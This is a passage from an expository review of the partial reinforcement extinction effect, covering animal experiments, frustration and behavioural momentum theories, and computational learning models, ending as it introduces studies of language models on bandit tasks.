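Here *p* is the estimate at the end of training, *q* is the estimate from the whole record including the new misses, and *N*ₑ is an adjusted sample size. When extinction has been short, *N*ₑ is a little over half the number of training trials. Gallistel sets the criterion at 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a change.

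For an animal with 200 training trials, half of them rewarded, the measure passes 3.3 after 63 misses, or about 31 expected rewards. By then *q* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. With 1,000 training trials and one reward in ten, the animal needs about 406 misses, or about 41 expected rewards. The figures of 31 and 41 are far closer to the pigeons' 50 than 3.5 and 4.4 are, and they still vary little between the two schedules. The detector is slow because it averages the new misses with a long record of success.

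Kakade and Dayan accept that animals might infer changes in reward, but they dispute the theory's account of how animals first learn to respond. The theory matches the speed of learning in autoshaping only if pigeons don't start pecking until the light appears to multiply the rate of reward about 300 times. But pigeons in an experiment by Jenkins, Barnes and Barrera learned within about 30 rewards when the light raised the rate only about ninefold. Kakade and Dayan compare the caution this would require to suspecting that a die is loaded only after rolling 60 ones in a row.

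Their alternative needs a much shorter memory. In a simplified version, the animal estimates the reward rate from the time it took to collect, for example, its last 50 rewards. If every trial was rewarded, those took 50 trials, and the estimate halves after 50 unrewarded trials because the same 50 rewards now span 100 trials. If one trial in ten was rewarded, the last 50 rewards took 500 trials, and the estimate takes another 500 unrewarded trials to halve. Such an animal shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect without keeping a full record or calculating any odds.

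### Reward rate or unrewarded trials?

An ordinary partial schedule lowers the rate of reward during a signal and also adds trials that end without food. Rate-estimation theory attributes the persistence to the lower rate, while Capaldi's theory attributes it to the unrewarded trials. In *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019) tried to separate the two factors. They trained rats to look for pellets in a food tray when a signal came on.

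Harris and colleagues' first two experiments changed the rate of reward without adding unrewarded trials. One signal brought one pellet on every trial, and another brought two. If a denser schedule makes the end of reward easier to detect, responding to the two-pellet signal should have extinguished faster, but they found no reliable difference. In both experiments, responding did extinguish more slowly for a signal rewarded on half its trials than for one rewarded on every trial, as is usual, so the procedure was sensitive enough to detect that effect. A defender of the rate theory could still reply that two pellets at once are one larger reward rather than two.

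That reply does not help with the other two experiments, which presented a signal A sometimes alone and sometimes with a second signal, X (AX). In one arrangement, AX brought food on only some trials, while A alone always did. Responding to AX extinguished more slowly than responding to A. In the other arrangement, AX always brought food, while A alone did so only sometimes. Responding to AX and to A extinguished at the same speed.

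Harris and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on learning about unrewarded trials, not on a difference in reward rate. If reward rate directly determined persistence, the partially rewarded configuration should have lasted longer in both arrangements, not just the first. The results make sense if the rats learned something about the unrewarded trials and attached it to whichever signal was present on them. In the first arrangement, they could attach it to X, which was absent when A appeared alone, so only AX gained the extra persistence. In the second, they had to attach it to A, which was also part of AX, so the persistence carried over to AX even though AX had always been rewarded.

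This is the strongest evidence against a purely time-based explanation. It also makes a signal-specific version of Capaldi's theory more plausible, because the rats evidently did not carry one general memory of failure from signal to signal.

Related work has similar findings. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Chan and Harris, 2019) found that the proportion of trials rewarded in training predicts how many trials extinction takes. The Sydney thesis found that the number of trials in extinction was the main influence on the effect, though it concluded overall that its results challenge both trial-based and time-based models.

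In a 2025 paper, Gallistel concedes part of the point. He accepts that when reward always coincides with the end of a signal, a change in the probability of reward per trial drives extinction. The animal can count the signal endings, so his change detector can work on trials instead of minutes. In the later theory, the animal still draws inferences from a stored record, but time is no longer the only thing recorded.

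Rats do appear to keep track of time while the rewards last. *Information, certainty, and learning* reports that during a signal they poked into the food tray about 22 times as often as they were rewarded, across a tenfold range of reward rates. Sanderson and colleagues discuss the possibility that the difference arises because an animal cannot be sure food isn't coming until the trial ends. It would then follow the reward rate continuously but learn about nonreward one trial at a time.

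Results from mice complicate this account. In mice that Sanderson and colleagues trained at matched reward rates, responding extinguished equally fast whether a signal had always brought sugar or had brought it half the time. The mice had nevertheless learned the difference, because just after a signal ended without sugar, they searched the food tray more if that signal had always brought it. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* also found no effect in mice, although other studies have found one in mice running for food and in mice that had learned to fear a shock. Storing the history of reward is evidently not enough to produce the effect. The animal must also use that history when it decides whether to continue.

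### Persistence as a reasonable inference

If explanations of this kind are right, an animal that keeps responding after partial reinforcement is not making a mistake. For an animal used to reward half the time, the chance of 20 misses in a row under the old schedule is about one in a million. For an animal used to reward one time in ten, the chance is about 12%, so giving up after 20 misses would be premature. The second animal may persist even though its tendency to respond was weaker throughout training.

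Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, argues that evolution has shaped animals to deal with sources of reward that change without warning. An animal must estimate, among other things, how long an act is likely to keep producing a reward. Gallistel adds that behaviour suited to natural conditions may be far from optimal in an experiment that does not reproduce them. A laboratory feeder that stops permanently may be a poor match for a natural patch of food, which can be empty one day and full the next.

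These explanations require the learner to retain something about the past besides the current strength of a habit. Suppose two animals are equally likely to respond at the end of training, one after a long partial schedule and the other after a short continuous one. If that likelihood were all they retained, they would react to the next unrewarded trial in the same way. To react differently, they need a memory of how often reward used to come, or of earlier unrewarded trials. The students Hochman and Erev tested would also need such a memory if they chose by contingent sampling.

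These explanations require very different amounts of memory. Gallistel's change detector needs a long record of events and a way to search it for when things changed. He contrasts it with rules that adjust an association slightly after each outcome, which average over the periods before and after a change instead of separating them. The window in Kakade and Dayan's simplified model needs only the times of the last few dozen rewards. Capaldi's rat needs even less. It only has to remember an unrewarded trial until the next trial begins, and it can then learn to run after unrewarded trials by the same process that teaches it to run when a light comes on.

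## Explanations based on frustration and on total reward received

A rat's persistence may depend on its emotions as well as its memory. Amsel's *Precis of Frustration Theory* (1994) summarises about forty years of work on the idea that partial reinforcement teaches an animal to keep going when it expects to be disappointed. John Nevin's behavioural momentum theory instead explains persistence by the total reward an animal has received in a situation. In most tests of the theory, more reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt, so the partial reinforcement extinction effect is an exception that needs explaining.

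### How frustration becomes a cue for going on

Amsel defines frustration as a temporary state that arises when an animal expects a reward and does not get it. A rat that has never found food in a goal box does not expect any there, so an empty box does not frustrate it.

A rat on a partial schedule finds food on some of its early runs and comes to expect food when it is in the alley. Once the expectation is strong enough, an empty goal box frustrates the rat. After several disappointments, the alley starts to evoke a learned form of this reaction, called anticipatory frustration, before the rat reaches the goal. At first this disrupts running by prompting competing responses such as hesitating or turning back. But if the rat keeps running, it sometimes finds food, which rewards it for running while anticipating frustration. Anticipatory frustration then becomes a cue for running, a step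 Amsel calls counterconditioning.

When the food stops for good, the partially rewarded rat again anticipates frustration and keeps running, as it has learned to. A continuously rewarded rat first experiences anticipatory frustration during extinction. It has not learned to run in that state, so the frustration disrupts its running and it soon stops.

Partial reinforcement does not guarantee this outcome. Amsel allows that some animals may remain in conflict and that others may learn to avoid the goal when they anticipate frustration. If they learn to avoid it, partial training makes them give up sooner.

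The theory resembles Capaldi's, except that the cue is an emotional expectation built up over all earlier trials instead of a memory of the latest ones. It also explains why rats given a large reward on every trial extinguish faster than rats given a small one. A large reward creates a larger expectation, so its absence is more frustrating.

### Evidence that frustration is involved

In 1952 Amsel and Roussel tested for frustration using a double runway, in which a rat runs down one alley to a goal box and then down a second alley to another. The rats ran faster in the second alley when the first box had unexpectedly been empty. Frustration might have energised them, or eating might have slowed the rats that found food. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports both explanations. When the pause between the two parts of a trial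 was 2 seconds, animals responded faster after a missing reward than after a delivered one. This difference disappeared as the pause lengthened to 20 seconds, both because the animals responded more slowly after a missing reward and because they responded faster after food.

Stress hormones also seem to contribute. Rats usually press a lever harder or faster briefly when food first stops. Papini and colleagues report that rats without adrenal glands learned to press a lever and later stopped when food was withheld, but did not show this early burst. The result supports the idea that missing rewards cause an emotional reaction, but does not show that the reaction produces lasting persistence.

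Drug studies test persistence more directly. According to Amsel, alcohol and the barbiturate sodium amytal reduce the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Papini and colleagues report that chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, eliminates it in rats. These results would be expected if the drugs blunt frustration, because a rat that feels little frustration cannot learn to keep running despite it. However, Green and colleagues note that chlordiazepoxide given just after a session also interferes with the memory of a reduced reward. A theory based on memory could therefore explain the drug's effect too.

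Pigeons' behaviour is harder for frustration theory to explain. They show the partial reinforcement extinction effect even with one trial a day, but Papini and colleagues found no convincing evidence that omitting a reward energises them as it does rats. Rats whose reward suddenly shrinks often respond less, for a while, than rats that have always received the small reward. Pigeons whose reward fell from 15 pellets to one adjusted gradually and showed no such drop. The drug haloperidol eliminates partial-reinforcement persistence in pigeons but has no significant effect on it in rats.

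Pigeons react to losing a reward. They will peck a key just to turn off a signal that no food is coming, and some attack a stuffed pigeon when their food stops. But Papini and colleagues leave open whether the birds' persistence depends on this reaction.

Experiments on young rats that Amsel describes raise a similar problem. Pups showed the partial reinforcement extinction effect at 14 days old but not at 11. The emotional drop in performance after a reward shrinks did not appear until about 25 days. So persistence develops before one of the main signs of frustration.

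Amsel suggested in response that infant and adult rats persist for different reasons. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is still immature in young rats. In adults, it helps detect when reward differs from what was expected and suppress the behaviour, which makes extinction fast after continuous reward. Partial reward during training can override this suppression, and damage to the hippocampus can weaken it. On this account, which Amsel calls highly provisional, the partial reinforcement extinction effect arises partly because continuously rewarded adults quit quickly.

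The cue for running also has to outlast any sensation left over from the previous trial. Rashotte and Surridge trained rats with three days between runs, and the rats' persistence survived a long break followed by a block of continuous reward. An expectation attached to the alley could last that long. Giving pigeons an unrelated task between trials stopped them from following a simple alternation of reward and nonreward but did not eliminate the partial reinforcement extinction effect. These results do not rule out memory, since an animal might recall an earlier trial when it returns to the same place.

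### Does persistence transfer to new situations?

Frustration theory treats frustration as the cue, so it predicts that an animal will repeat whatever it learned to do when frustrated, even in a different place and for a different reward.

*Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?* (Rick, Donaire and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ross tested this in 1964. Hungry rats first ran for food on a partial or a continuous schedule. They then learned to run for water in a different apparatus, where every run earned water. When the water stopped, the rats that had received food only some of the time kept running longer. Both groups had received water on every run, so the water schedule cannot explain the difference. Other rats, which had learned to climb for food on a partial schedule, gave up running for water sooner. This suggests that the rats had learned a particular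 response to frustration, which helped them persist only if it was compatible with the new task.

Several other experiments found that persistence transferred from one situation to another. Amsel describes rats that pressed a lever for food and later ran down an alley once a day. The more presses each pellet had required, the longer the rats kept running when food stopped, and some of this difference survived a two-month break and further training. In other experiments, rats that had learned to approach food despite electric shocks also persisted longer when the food stopped.

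Even shocks given outside the task increased later persistence. Amsel takes this as evidence that animals can learn to tolerate disruption in general. But the shocks did not accompany any rewarded response, so the original counterconditioning account can explain their effect only with a further assumption about how animals get used to unpleasant events.

Rick and colleagues tested transfer again and found little support for it. In their first experiment, 16 rats each made 50 runs down an alley. Half of the rats got food on every run, and the others got it on half their runs. All the rats then spent 30 sessions in a box with a running wheel, where a food pellet arrived every minute whatever they did. Rats often run a great deal under these conditions, and one explanation is that waiting for food frustrates them. Rats from the partial schedule should therefore have run more in the wheel, but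 the overall difference was not significant, and the groups differed reliably in only one session.

The second experiment reversed the order. Sixteen new rats first spent time in the box with the wheel, where half received one pellet a minute and the other half received all 60 pellets at the start. Both groups then found food on every run in the alley until the researchers stopped providing it. Rick and colleagues found no difference in how quickly the two groups stopped running.

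These results limit the claim that persistence transfers widely, but they do not overturn Ross's finding. The groups had only eight rats each, and the first experiment measured wheel running while the rats were still receiving food. Rick and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for food in the box may cause less frustration than the theory assumes.

Transfer between signals is another difficulty for the frustration explanation. If frustration triggers persistence wherever it occurs, a rat trained with one partially rewarded signal and one continuously rewarded signal should persist with both. Amsel cites experiments in which rats ran in a black alley on one schedule and a white alley on the other, and extinguished more slowly in both than rats that had always found food in both. But in the experiments by Harris and colleagues, some of the added persistence was specific to the partially rewarded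 signal. Frustration may spread persistence between situations, but it cannot explain all of the persistence.

### Behavioural momentum

Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. In their theory, response rate depends mainly on how the response produces reward, while resistance to disruption depends on how much reward the animal receives in that situation, including reward it would get without responding.

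In one of Nevin's experiments, pigeons pecked a key under two alternating signals. Pecking earned about 60 rewards an hour under one signal and 20 under the other. Nevin then disrupted the pecking by giving the birds free food between signals. Pecking fell under both signals, but by a smaller proportion under the signal with more frequent rewards. Feeding the birds before a session had the same effect, as did stopping the rewards.

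Nevin and colleagues separated mass from response rate in a 1990 experiment. Pigeons could peck a right-hand key under each of three signals, and under one of them, pecking a left-hand key also gave food.

| Signal | Rewards per hour, right key | Rewards per hour, left key | Pecking on the right key in training | Resistance to disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 | Lowest | High |
| B | 15 | 0 | Middle | Low |
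| C | 60 | 0 | Highest | High |

Food from the left key made the birds peck the right key less often, but it also made their right-key pecking harder to disrupt. Pecking under signals A and C withstood disruption about equally well, as expected if total reward determines mass. Other researchers found similar effects of extra reward in rats, in students typing while a puzzle book was available, and in adults with intellectual disabilities sorting objects when someone turned on a television.

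Nevin and Grace describe a similar unwelcome result in treatment. Rewarding a child for eating properly made the child's thefts of food much less frequent but more persistent. When staff physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than in an earlier period without those rewards.

### Reconciling momentum with partial reinforcement

If more reward makes behaviour more durable, a continuously rewarded response should outlast a partially rewarded one. Nevin and Grace acknowledge that extinction usually shows the opposite, and explain it by separating two effects of stopping reward. The response no longer produces anything, and the situation also changes, because rewards that used to be part of it have disappeared. The second change is greater when rewards were frequent. Their equation is

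log₁₀(*B*ₓ / *B*₀) = −*x*(*c* + *dr*) / *r*^*a*.

Here *B*₀ is the response rate before extinction, *B*ₓ is the rate after *x* sessions of extinction, and *r* is the number of rewards per hour in training. The term *c* is the effect of ending the connection between response and reward, and *dr* is the effect of the change in the situation, where *d* sets how much each reward per hour contributes. The denominator, *r*^*a*, is the behaviour's mass, and *a* determines how quickly mass grows with reward. From the 1990 pigeon data, Nevin and Grace estimated *a* = 0.35 and *d* = 0.001, with *c* set at 1.

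Suppose two pigeons peck equally fast, but one is rewarded for every peck and earns 4,000 rewards an hour, while the other is rewarded for one peck in ten and earns 400. The first pigeon's behaviour has a mass of 18.2, and the second's has a mass of 8.1. The disrupting force in extinction is 1 + 0.001 × 4,000 = 5 for the first pigeon and 1.4 for the second. The first pigeon's pecking falls faster because the force on it is about 3.6 times as great, while its mass is only about 2.2 times as great.

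For comparison, the table includes prefeeding, meaning food given before a session. Pecking still earns the usual rewards during the session, so the equation for prefeeding has no *dr* term, and its estimated force is 1.45 on both schedules.

| Disruption, after three sessions | Pecking left, one peck in ten rewarded | Pecking left, every peck rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, if the change in the situation had no effect | 43% | 68% |
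| Extinction, with that effect included | 30% | 15% |
| Prefeeding | 29% | 58% |

The continuously rewarded behaviour withstands prefeeding much better than the intermittently rewarded behaviour. It would also last longer in extinction if only the loss of the contingency mattered, but the change in the situation makes it stop sooner.

With these estimates, behaviour is most persistent in extinction after roughly 500 rewards an hour. Below that, thinner schedules make it less persistent. A pigeon rewarded for one peck in a hundred, or 40 times an hour, would peck at only about 14% of its original rate after three sessions, slightly less than the continuously rewarded bird. By contrast, the ideal learner that counts missed rewards needs more unrewarded responses to detect the end of reward as the schedule gets thinner. The 500 figure is uncertain because Nevin and Grace estimated it from birds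 that had earned only 15 to 60 rewards an hour.

### Objections and later models

The equation accounts for 91% of the variation in the 1990 data, but this is a weak test because, as Nevin and Grace point out, they estimated four parameters from only nine measurements. They also accept that the equation cannot be entirely right. The change in the situation should matter less as extinction goes on and the animal gets used to the change, but *d* stays constant. The equation also cannot produce the early burst of responding that often follows the end of reward.

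Other experiments conflict with the general rule that richer reward protects behaviour from disruption. Some found no difference between rich and lean schedules when researchers disrupted behaviour with drugs, or with free food during the signals.

The equation also describes training only by its rate of reward, so equal rates should produce equal declines. That is hard to reconcile with the rat study that found slower extinction after partial reinforcement at matched rates, and with the experiments by Harris and colleagues, in which reward rate alone did not explain persistence.

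Later researchers extended the theory to treatments that reward an alternative behaviour, such as asking for attention instead of hitting. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a version by Nevin and Shahan:

*B*ₜ / *B*₀ = 10^[−*t*(*c* + *dr* + *pR*ₐ) / (*r* + *R*ₐ)^0.5].

Here *t* is time in treatment, *R*ₐ is the rate of reward for the alternative behaviour, and *p* is how strongly that reward disrupts the old behaviour. When the alternative reward stops, its disrupting effect, *pR*ₐ, disappears. But the reward has already added to the old behaviour's mass, so *R*ₐ remains in the denominator. The theory therefore predicts resurgence, the return of the old behaviour.

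Behavioural momentum theory suggests reducing resurgence by rewarding the problem behaviour less often before treatment, rewarding the alternative less often during treatment, and extending treatment. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) examined these strategies separately and together in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*.

The clinical evidence is mixed. Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, found only seven studies from 2014 to 2024 that used either theory in advance to plan treatment for problem behaviour or predict its results. In three of them, the planned treatments worked better and lasted longer than treatments designed without the theories. But two studies found that the length of treatment made little difference to resurgence,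 and another found that how often the alternative behaviour was rewarded had no reliable effect.

Kranak and colleagues report that recent work has exposed limitations in momentum theory, and that evidence for a newer model, Resurgence as Choice, is promising. This model does not need a behavioural mass. In it, the old behaviour and the alternative are competing options, and the person divides their responses between them according to their relative value. When the alternative brings less reward, the old behaviour becomes relatively more attractive, even if it still brings none. In the seventh study, large early cuts in the alternative reward led to more resurgence than a series of fixed reductions, which is consistent with this model. The model's emphasis on competing options also fits Hochman and Erev's finding that students persisted longer when the other button gave little reward.

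The idea that frequent reward builds a more robust disposition could hold even if some details of Nevin and Grace's equation are wrong. Given a choice, animals respond more to a signal for continuous reward than to one for partial reward, and Nevin and Grace treat such preferences as a separate measure of mass. Most direct tests of disruption compare richer and leaner partial schedules, so they give less direct support to the claim that continuous reward builds a more robust disposition than partial reward. If that claim is correct, behaviour extinguishes faster after continuous reward because the end of reward is a more abrupt change, not because the disposition is weaker.

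## Which artificial learning rules reproduce the effect

Explanations of the partial reinforcement extinction effect are hard to test separately in animals, because nobody can remove a rat's memory or frustration and leave everything else in place. Researchers can do this with a simulated learner, because they choose its parts. The simplest simulated learners show the opposite of the effect, and several research groups have worked out what those learners lack.

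### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for learning from errors in 1972. The learner keeps one number, *V*, for each signal or action. This is the reward it currently expects. After each trial it compares *V* with the reward it received, *r*, and moves *V* part of the way towards it:

*V* ← *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

The learning rate, *a*, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in artificial reinforcement learning, uses a closely related update.

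Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the learner keeps responding until *V* drops below 0.1. After long training on continuous reward, *V* is close to 1. Each miss then reduces *V* by a tenth, to 0.9 after one miss, 0.81 after two, and below 0.1 after 22. After long training on 50% reward, *V* hovers around 0.5 and drops below 0.1 after 16 misses.

| Reward in training | *V* when reward stops | Misses until *V* is below 0.1 | Misses until *V* has halved |
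|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 1 | 22 | 7 |
| Half of trials | 0.5 | 16 | 7 |
| A quarter of trials | 0.25 | 9 | 7 |

The rule therefore predicts that partial reinforcement makes extinction faster, the reverse of the usual finding in animals. The partially rewarded learner starts extinction at about the level the continuously rewarded one reaches after six or seven unrewarded trials, and from there the two follow the same path. Changing the quitting threshold or the learning rate doesn't reverse the prediction, as long as both learners share the same values. Measuring each learner against its own starting level doesn't reproduce the animal finding either, because *V* then falls equally fast on every schedule.

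Some animals behave roughly as the rule predicts. Muzio and colleagues trained toads to run for water, and when the runs were widely spaced, the toads extinguished more slowly after continuous reward than after partial reward. Rats and pigeons must learn differently from the rule in some way.

### Learning more slowly from noisy rewards

The same rule could reproduce the effect if its learning rate depended on experience. In the example above, the learner on 50% reward would outlast the one on continuous reward if its learning rate in extinction were below about 0.07 while the other's stayed at 0.1.

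Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give a reason why it might be. An unexpected miss can mean that the world has changed, in which case the learner should revise its expectation quickly. It can also be mere noise, in which case the learner should mostly ignore it. In their model the learning rate is

*a* = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

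where *w* is the learner's uncertainty about the current reward rate, *v* is its estimate of how fast that rate changes, and *s* is its estimate of how noisy individual rewards are. If *w* + *v* is 1 and *s* is 9, the learning rate is 0.1. If *s* is 19, the rate is 0.05, and a learner starting from *V* = 0.5 needs 32 misses to drop below 0.1 instead of 16.

The learner has to estimate change and noise from the same outcomes. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but a drifting reward rate tends to make neighbouring trials resemble each other, while noise makes them less alike. A steady 50% schedule produces runs of similar outcomes only by chance, so the model attributes the schedule's irregularity mostly to noise. When Piray and Daw simulated 50% and 100% schedules, the model started extinction with a lower learning rate after the 50% schedule.

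The model's noise estimate produces the effect. Earlier models estimated only how fast the world was changing and treated the noise as known. In those models, partial reward wrongly raises the estimated rate of change, which speeds up learning and leads to the wrong prediction.

Piray and Daw's model also accounts for an experiment in which omitted outcomes sped up later learning. Hall and Pearce trained rats with a tone that predicted a moderate shock, then made the shock stronger. Rats that heard the tone a few times without a shock just before this change learned about the stronger shock faster than rats that did not. Those omissions came suddenly after a long stable period, so in the model they count as evidence of change. The same number of omissions can therefore slow later learning or speed it up, depending on whether they are spread through training or come together at the end.

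### Recognising a new situation

Piray and Daw's learner still extinguishes by unlearning, since *V* falls until little is left. In animals, the old learning often survives extinction. In an effect called renewal, a rat learns a response in one box, stops making it in a second box where it goes unrewarded, and makes it again when returned to the first.

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, built a learner that could reproduce renewal. As Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) explain in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, it runs two processes at once. One updates values by temporal-difference learning. The other assigns each observation to a "state" by comparing it with a stored prototype for each existing state. An observation includes the surroundings, the signal, whether reward has just arrived, and the time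 since the last reward. If no prototype matches closely enough, the learner creates a new state with a value of zero. It does this more readily after rewards have repeatedly fallen short of its predictions.

This learner can show the partial reinforcement extinction effect because it uses the time since the last reward. Suppose the two earlier learners with *a* = 0.1 can now create states. The continuously rewarded one has never waited more than one trial for a reward. After, say, five misses, its situation matches no existing state, so it creates a new one with a value of zero and stops responding. The learner on 50% reward has often waited two or three trials and occasionally five or more. Its misses still fit the training state, so it may stay there until *V* is too low to keep it responding, which takes 16 misses. The continuously rewarded learner now stops first, even though the rule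 for updating *V* hasn't changed.

Fast extinction can also leave more of the original learning in place than slow extinction. In this case, *V* is still 0.59 in the learner's old state, so the response will come back if something returns the learner to that state.

Gershman and colleagues object to some details. A new state starts with a value of zero, so the learner should not respond in a box it has never seen. But animals that have learned a response in one box and lost it in a second often respond again in a third. They propose replacing the matching of prototypes with statistical inference about hidden causes. The learner assumes that each trial has one cause it cannot observe, such as "the experimenter is giving food" or "the experimenter has stopped", and that this cause sets the probabilities of the signal, the surroundings and the reward. Before it sees what happens on the next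 trial, it gives these probabilities to the possible causes:

- for a cause it already knows, *N* / (*t* + α)
- for a new cause, α / (*t* + α)

Here *t* is the number of trials so far, *N* is the number of those trials the learner has attributed to that cause, and α sets how readily it expects new causes. The learner then checks how well each cause fits what it observes.

In a simplified case, α = 1 and the learner attends only to reward. After attributing 20 training trials to a single cause, it gives a new cause a probability of 1 in 21. If all 20 trials brought food, the chance of a miss (a trial without food) is 1 in 22 under the old cause and 1 in 2 under a new one, so the first miss raises the probability of a new cause to about 35%. If only 10 of the 20 trials brought food, the chance of a miss is 1 in 2 under either cause, so the probability of a new cause stays at about 5%. The partially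 rewarded learner persists because it treats extinction as a continuation of training. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* also explains the effect as a shift in beliefs about hidden states.

### An experiment on gradual extinction

If a sudden change makes an animal store extinction as a separate memory, a gradual change might make it revise the old memory instead. Gershman and other colleagues tested this idea in rats in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. The rats first heard three tones, each ending with a foot shock. A day later they heard 24 more. One group received no further shocks. A second received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third also received five shocks, but on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

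The researchers then measured how much of each tone the rats spent frozen, a sign of fear. In one experiment, they tested the rats again after 30 days. In another, with different rats, they gave two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and tested the rats a day later.

| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction, first experiment | 30 days later | End of extinction, second experiment | After two reminder shocks |
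|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Increasingly rare | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Increasingly frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reminder shocks brought back a lot of fear in two of the groups but very little in the rats whose shocks had tapered off. This wasn't due to the number of shocks, because the group with increasingly frequent shocks had just as many. The result after 30 days is similar but weaker evidence, since fear in the ordinary extinction group had risen by only 4 points. The groups were also small (8 to 16 rats each). Gradual extinction also had a short-term drawback, since in the first experiment the rats that received shocks during extinction froze more the next day than those that did not.

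This differs from the partial reinforcement extinction effect because the irregular schedule came during extinction instead of before it. But the theory links the two. If partial reinforcement in training leads an animal to treat training and extinction as one situation, extinction should be slow and should also change the original memory. The researchers therefore predict that fear learned on a partial schedule will be less likely to return once it has gone, but they did not test this. If they are right, a behaviour can last longer after reward stops and yet be less likely to come back later.

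### Adding an expectation of omission

In *Affective–associative two-process theory*, Robert Lowe and colleagues started with an actor–critic, a common reinforcement learning design. One part, the critic, predicts reward, and the other, the actor, uses the critic's prediction errors to strengthen or weaken links between signals and responses. On its own, this learner finishes training with a link strength of 1.0 for a continuously rewarded signal and 0.5 for one rewarded half the time. The stronger link takes longer to unlearn, so the continuously rewarded response lasts longer after rewards stop.

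Lowe and colleagues gave the critic a second estimate, of how likely the reward is to be omitted. They interpret this estimate as an affective state close to Amsel's anticipatory frustration and let it trigger responses directly. Responses that succeed while the learner expects an omission become linked to that expectation.

Lowe and colleagues used a learning model to simulate an experiment by Kruse and Overmier, in which rats had two signals and two levers. After one signal, pressing the first lever always brought food. After the other signal, pressing the second lever brought food half the time. The simulated rat learns to press the second lever while expecting food to be omitted. When the food stops altogether, the rat comes to expect omissions after both signals, and this expectation always pushes it towards the second lever. This helps to maintain the partially rewarded response. It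 also draws the rat away from the lever that used to bring food every time, a change they call "a sort of counterfeit extinction".

The model can also explain the opposite result. In an experiment by Svartdal, people had to apply the same rule after either of two coloured lights, and their correct answers succeeded 80% of the time after one light and 40% after the other. In extinction, they kept to the rule for longer after the 80% light. In the simulation, expecting an omission supports the same response after both lights, so it gives the 40% light no advantage. The remaining difference is that people had learned the rule better on the richer schedule. This may explain some of the disagreement between experiments in which one individual experiences both schedules.

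The model could not reproduce Kruse and Overmier's result with the route from expectation to response removed, and it could not learn properly without the ordinary link from signal to response. The learning rates also mattered, because the model had to learn to expect omissions faster than the link between that expectation and the response weakened. Once the model expects omissions, they no longer produce a prediction error, so nothing weakens the link further. If it learns to expect them too slowly, the link wears away first and the effect reverses.

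The account is less helpful for the runway experiments, in which each rat had one schedule and one thing to do. The continuously rewarded rat had no second lever to switch to, so its fast extinction would have to have some other cause.

Seitz and colleagues also simulated their proposal that unrewarded pecks build up a separate tendency to hold back. Their 1,000 simulated pigeons showed the effect, and lost it when the key was missing on unrewarded trials, as the theory requires. But in their equations the tendency to hold back can only grow. With enough training, a pigeon on a partial schedule would stop pecking altogether even while it was still getting grain, which Seitz and colleagues acknowledge real animals do not do. *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model* uses a similar separation in a simulation of the brain's fear circuit, where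 the effect depends on how strongly the extinction neurons act on the fear neurons.

### Networks that learn to use a memory

A researcher designed the extra part in each of these models. Some neural networks can acquire such a part through training if they can store a record of recent events.

A recurrent network passes a set of internal activity values, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) was one of the first papers to use such networks for what researchers now call meta-reinforcement learning. In this method, researchers train the network on many related tasks and give it the latest reward as an input at each step. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the network gradually learns what the tasks have in common during training, while its hidden state adapts quickly to the current task. After training, the network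 still changes its behaviour in response to reward on a new task, even if researchers freeze its weights. On simple problems, these networks do almost as well as algorithms that are optimal in the long run.

A network with fixed weights can therefore count misses as the ideal learner did. It has to keep an estimate of the earlier reward probability, *p*, and a running total. Each miss adds −ln(1 − *p*) to the total, which is about 0.69 if reward used to come half the time and 0.105 if it came one time in ten. The network gives up when the total passes a fixed limit. This calculation is the same in every task, so the weights can encode it, and the hidden state can store the estimate and the total, which are the only parts that change.

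Training will not necessarily produce this calculation. Learning it would help an agent if the training tasks included sources of reward that stopped without warning after delivering rewards at different rates. An agent that left an infrequent source too early, or a frequent one too late, would then collect less reward than one that adjusted how long it persisted. If the rewards in training never stopped, the network would gain nothing by learning when to quit. There is evidence that recurrent networks learn something similar. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that recurrent agents come to adjust their learning rate to how changeable their environment is, which is half of what Piray and Daw built into their model by hand.

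If a language model's prompt lists its earlier choices and what each one earned, the model can reread the whole list before choosing again. It then has the information that the miss-counting inference needs without any change to its weights, though it may not use that information as an ideal learner would. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which language models learned from several earlier choice problems that researchers had added to the prompt.

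### How language models respond to losses

Researchers have studied this question mostly with bandit tasks, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward it does not know. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to choose between two planets in search of gold coins. They ran each model 200 times in each condition, with 100 trials per run. The prompt for each trial listed all earlier choices and their results.

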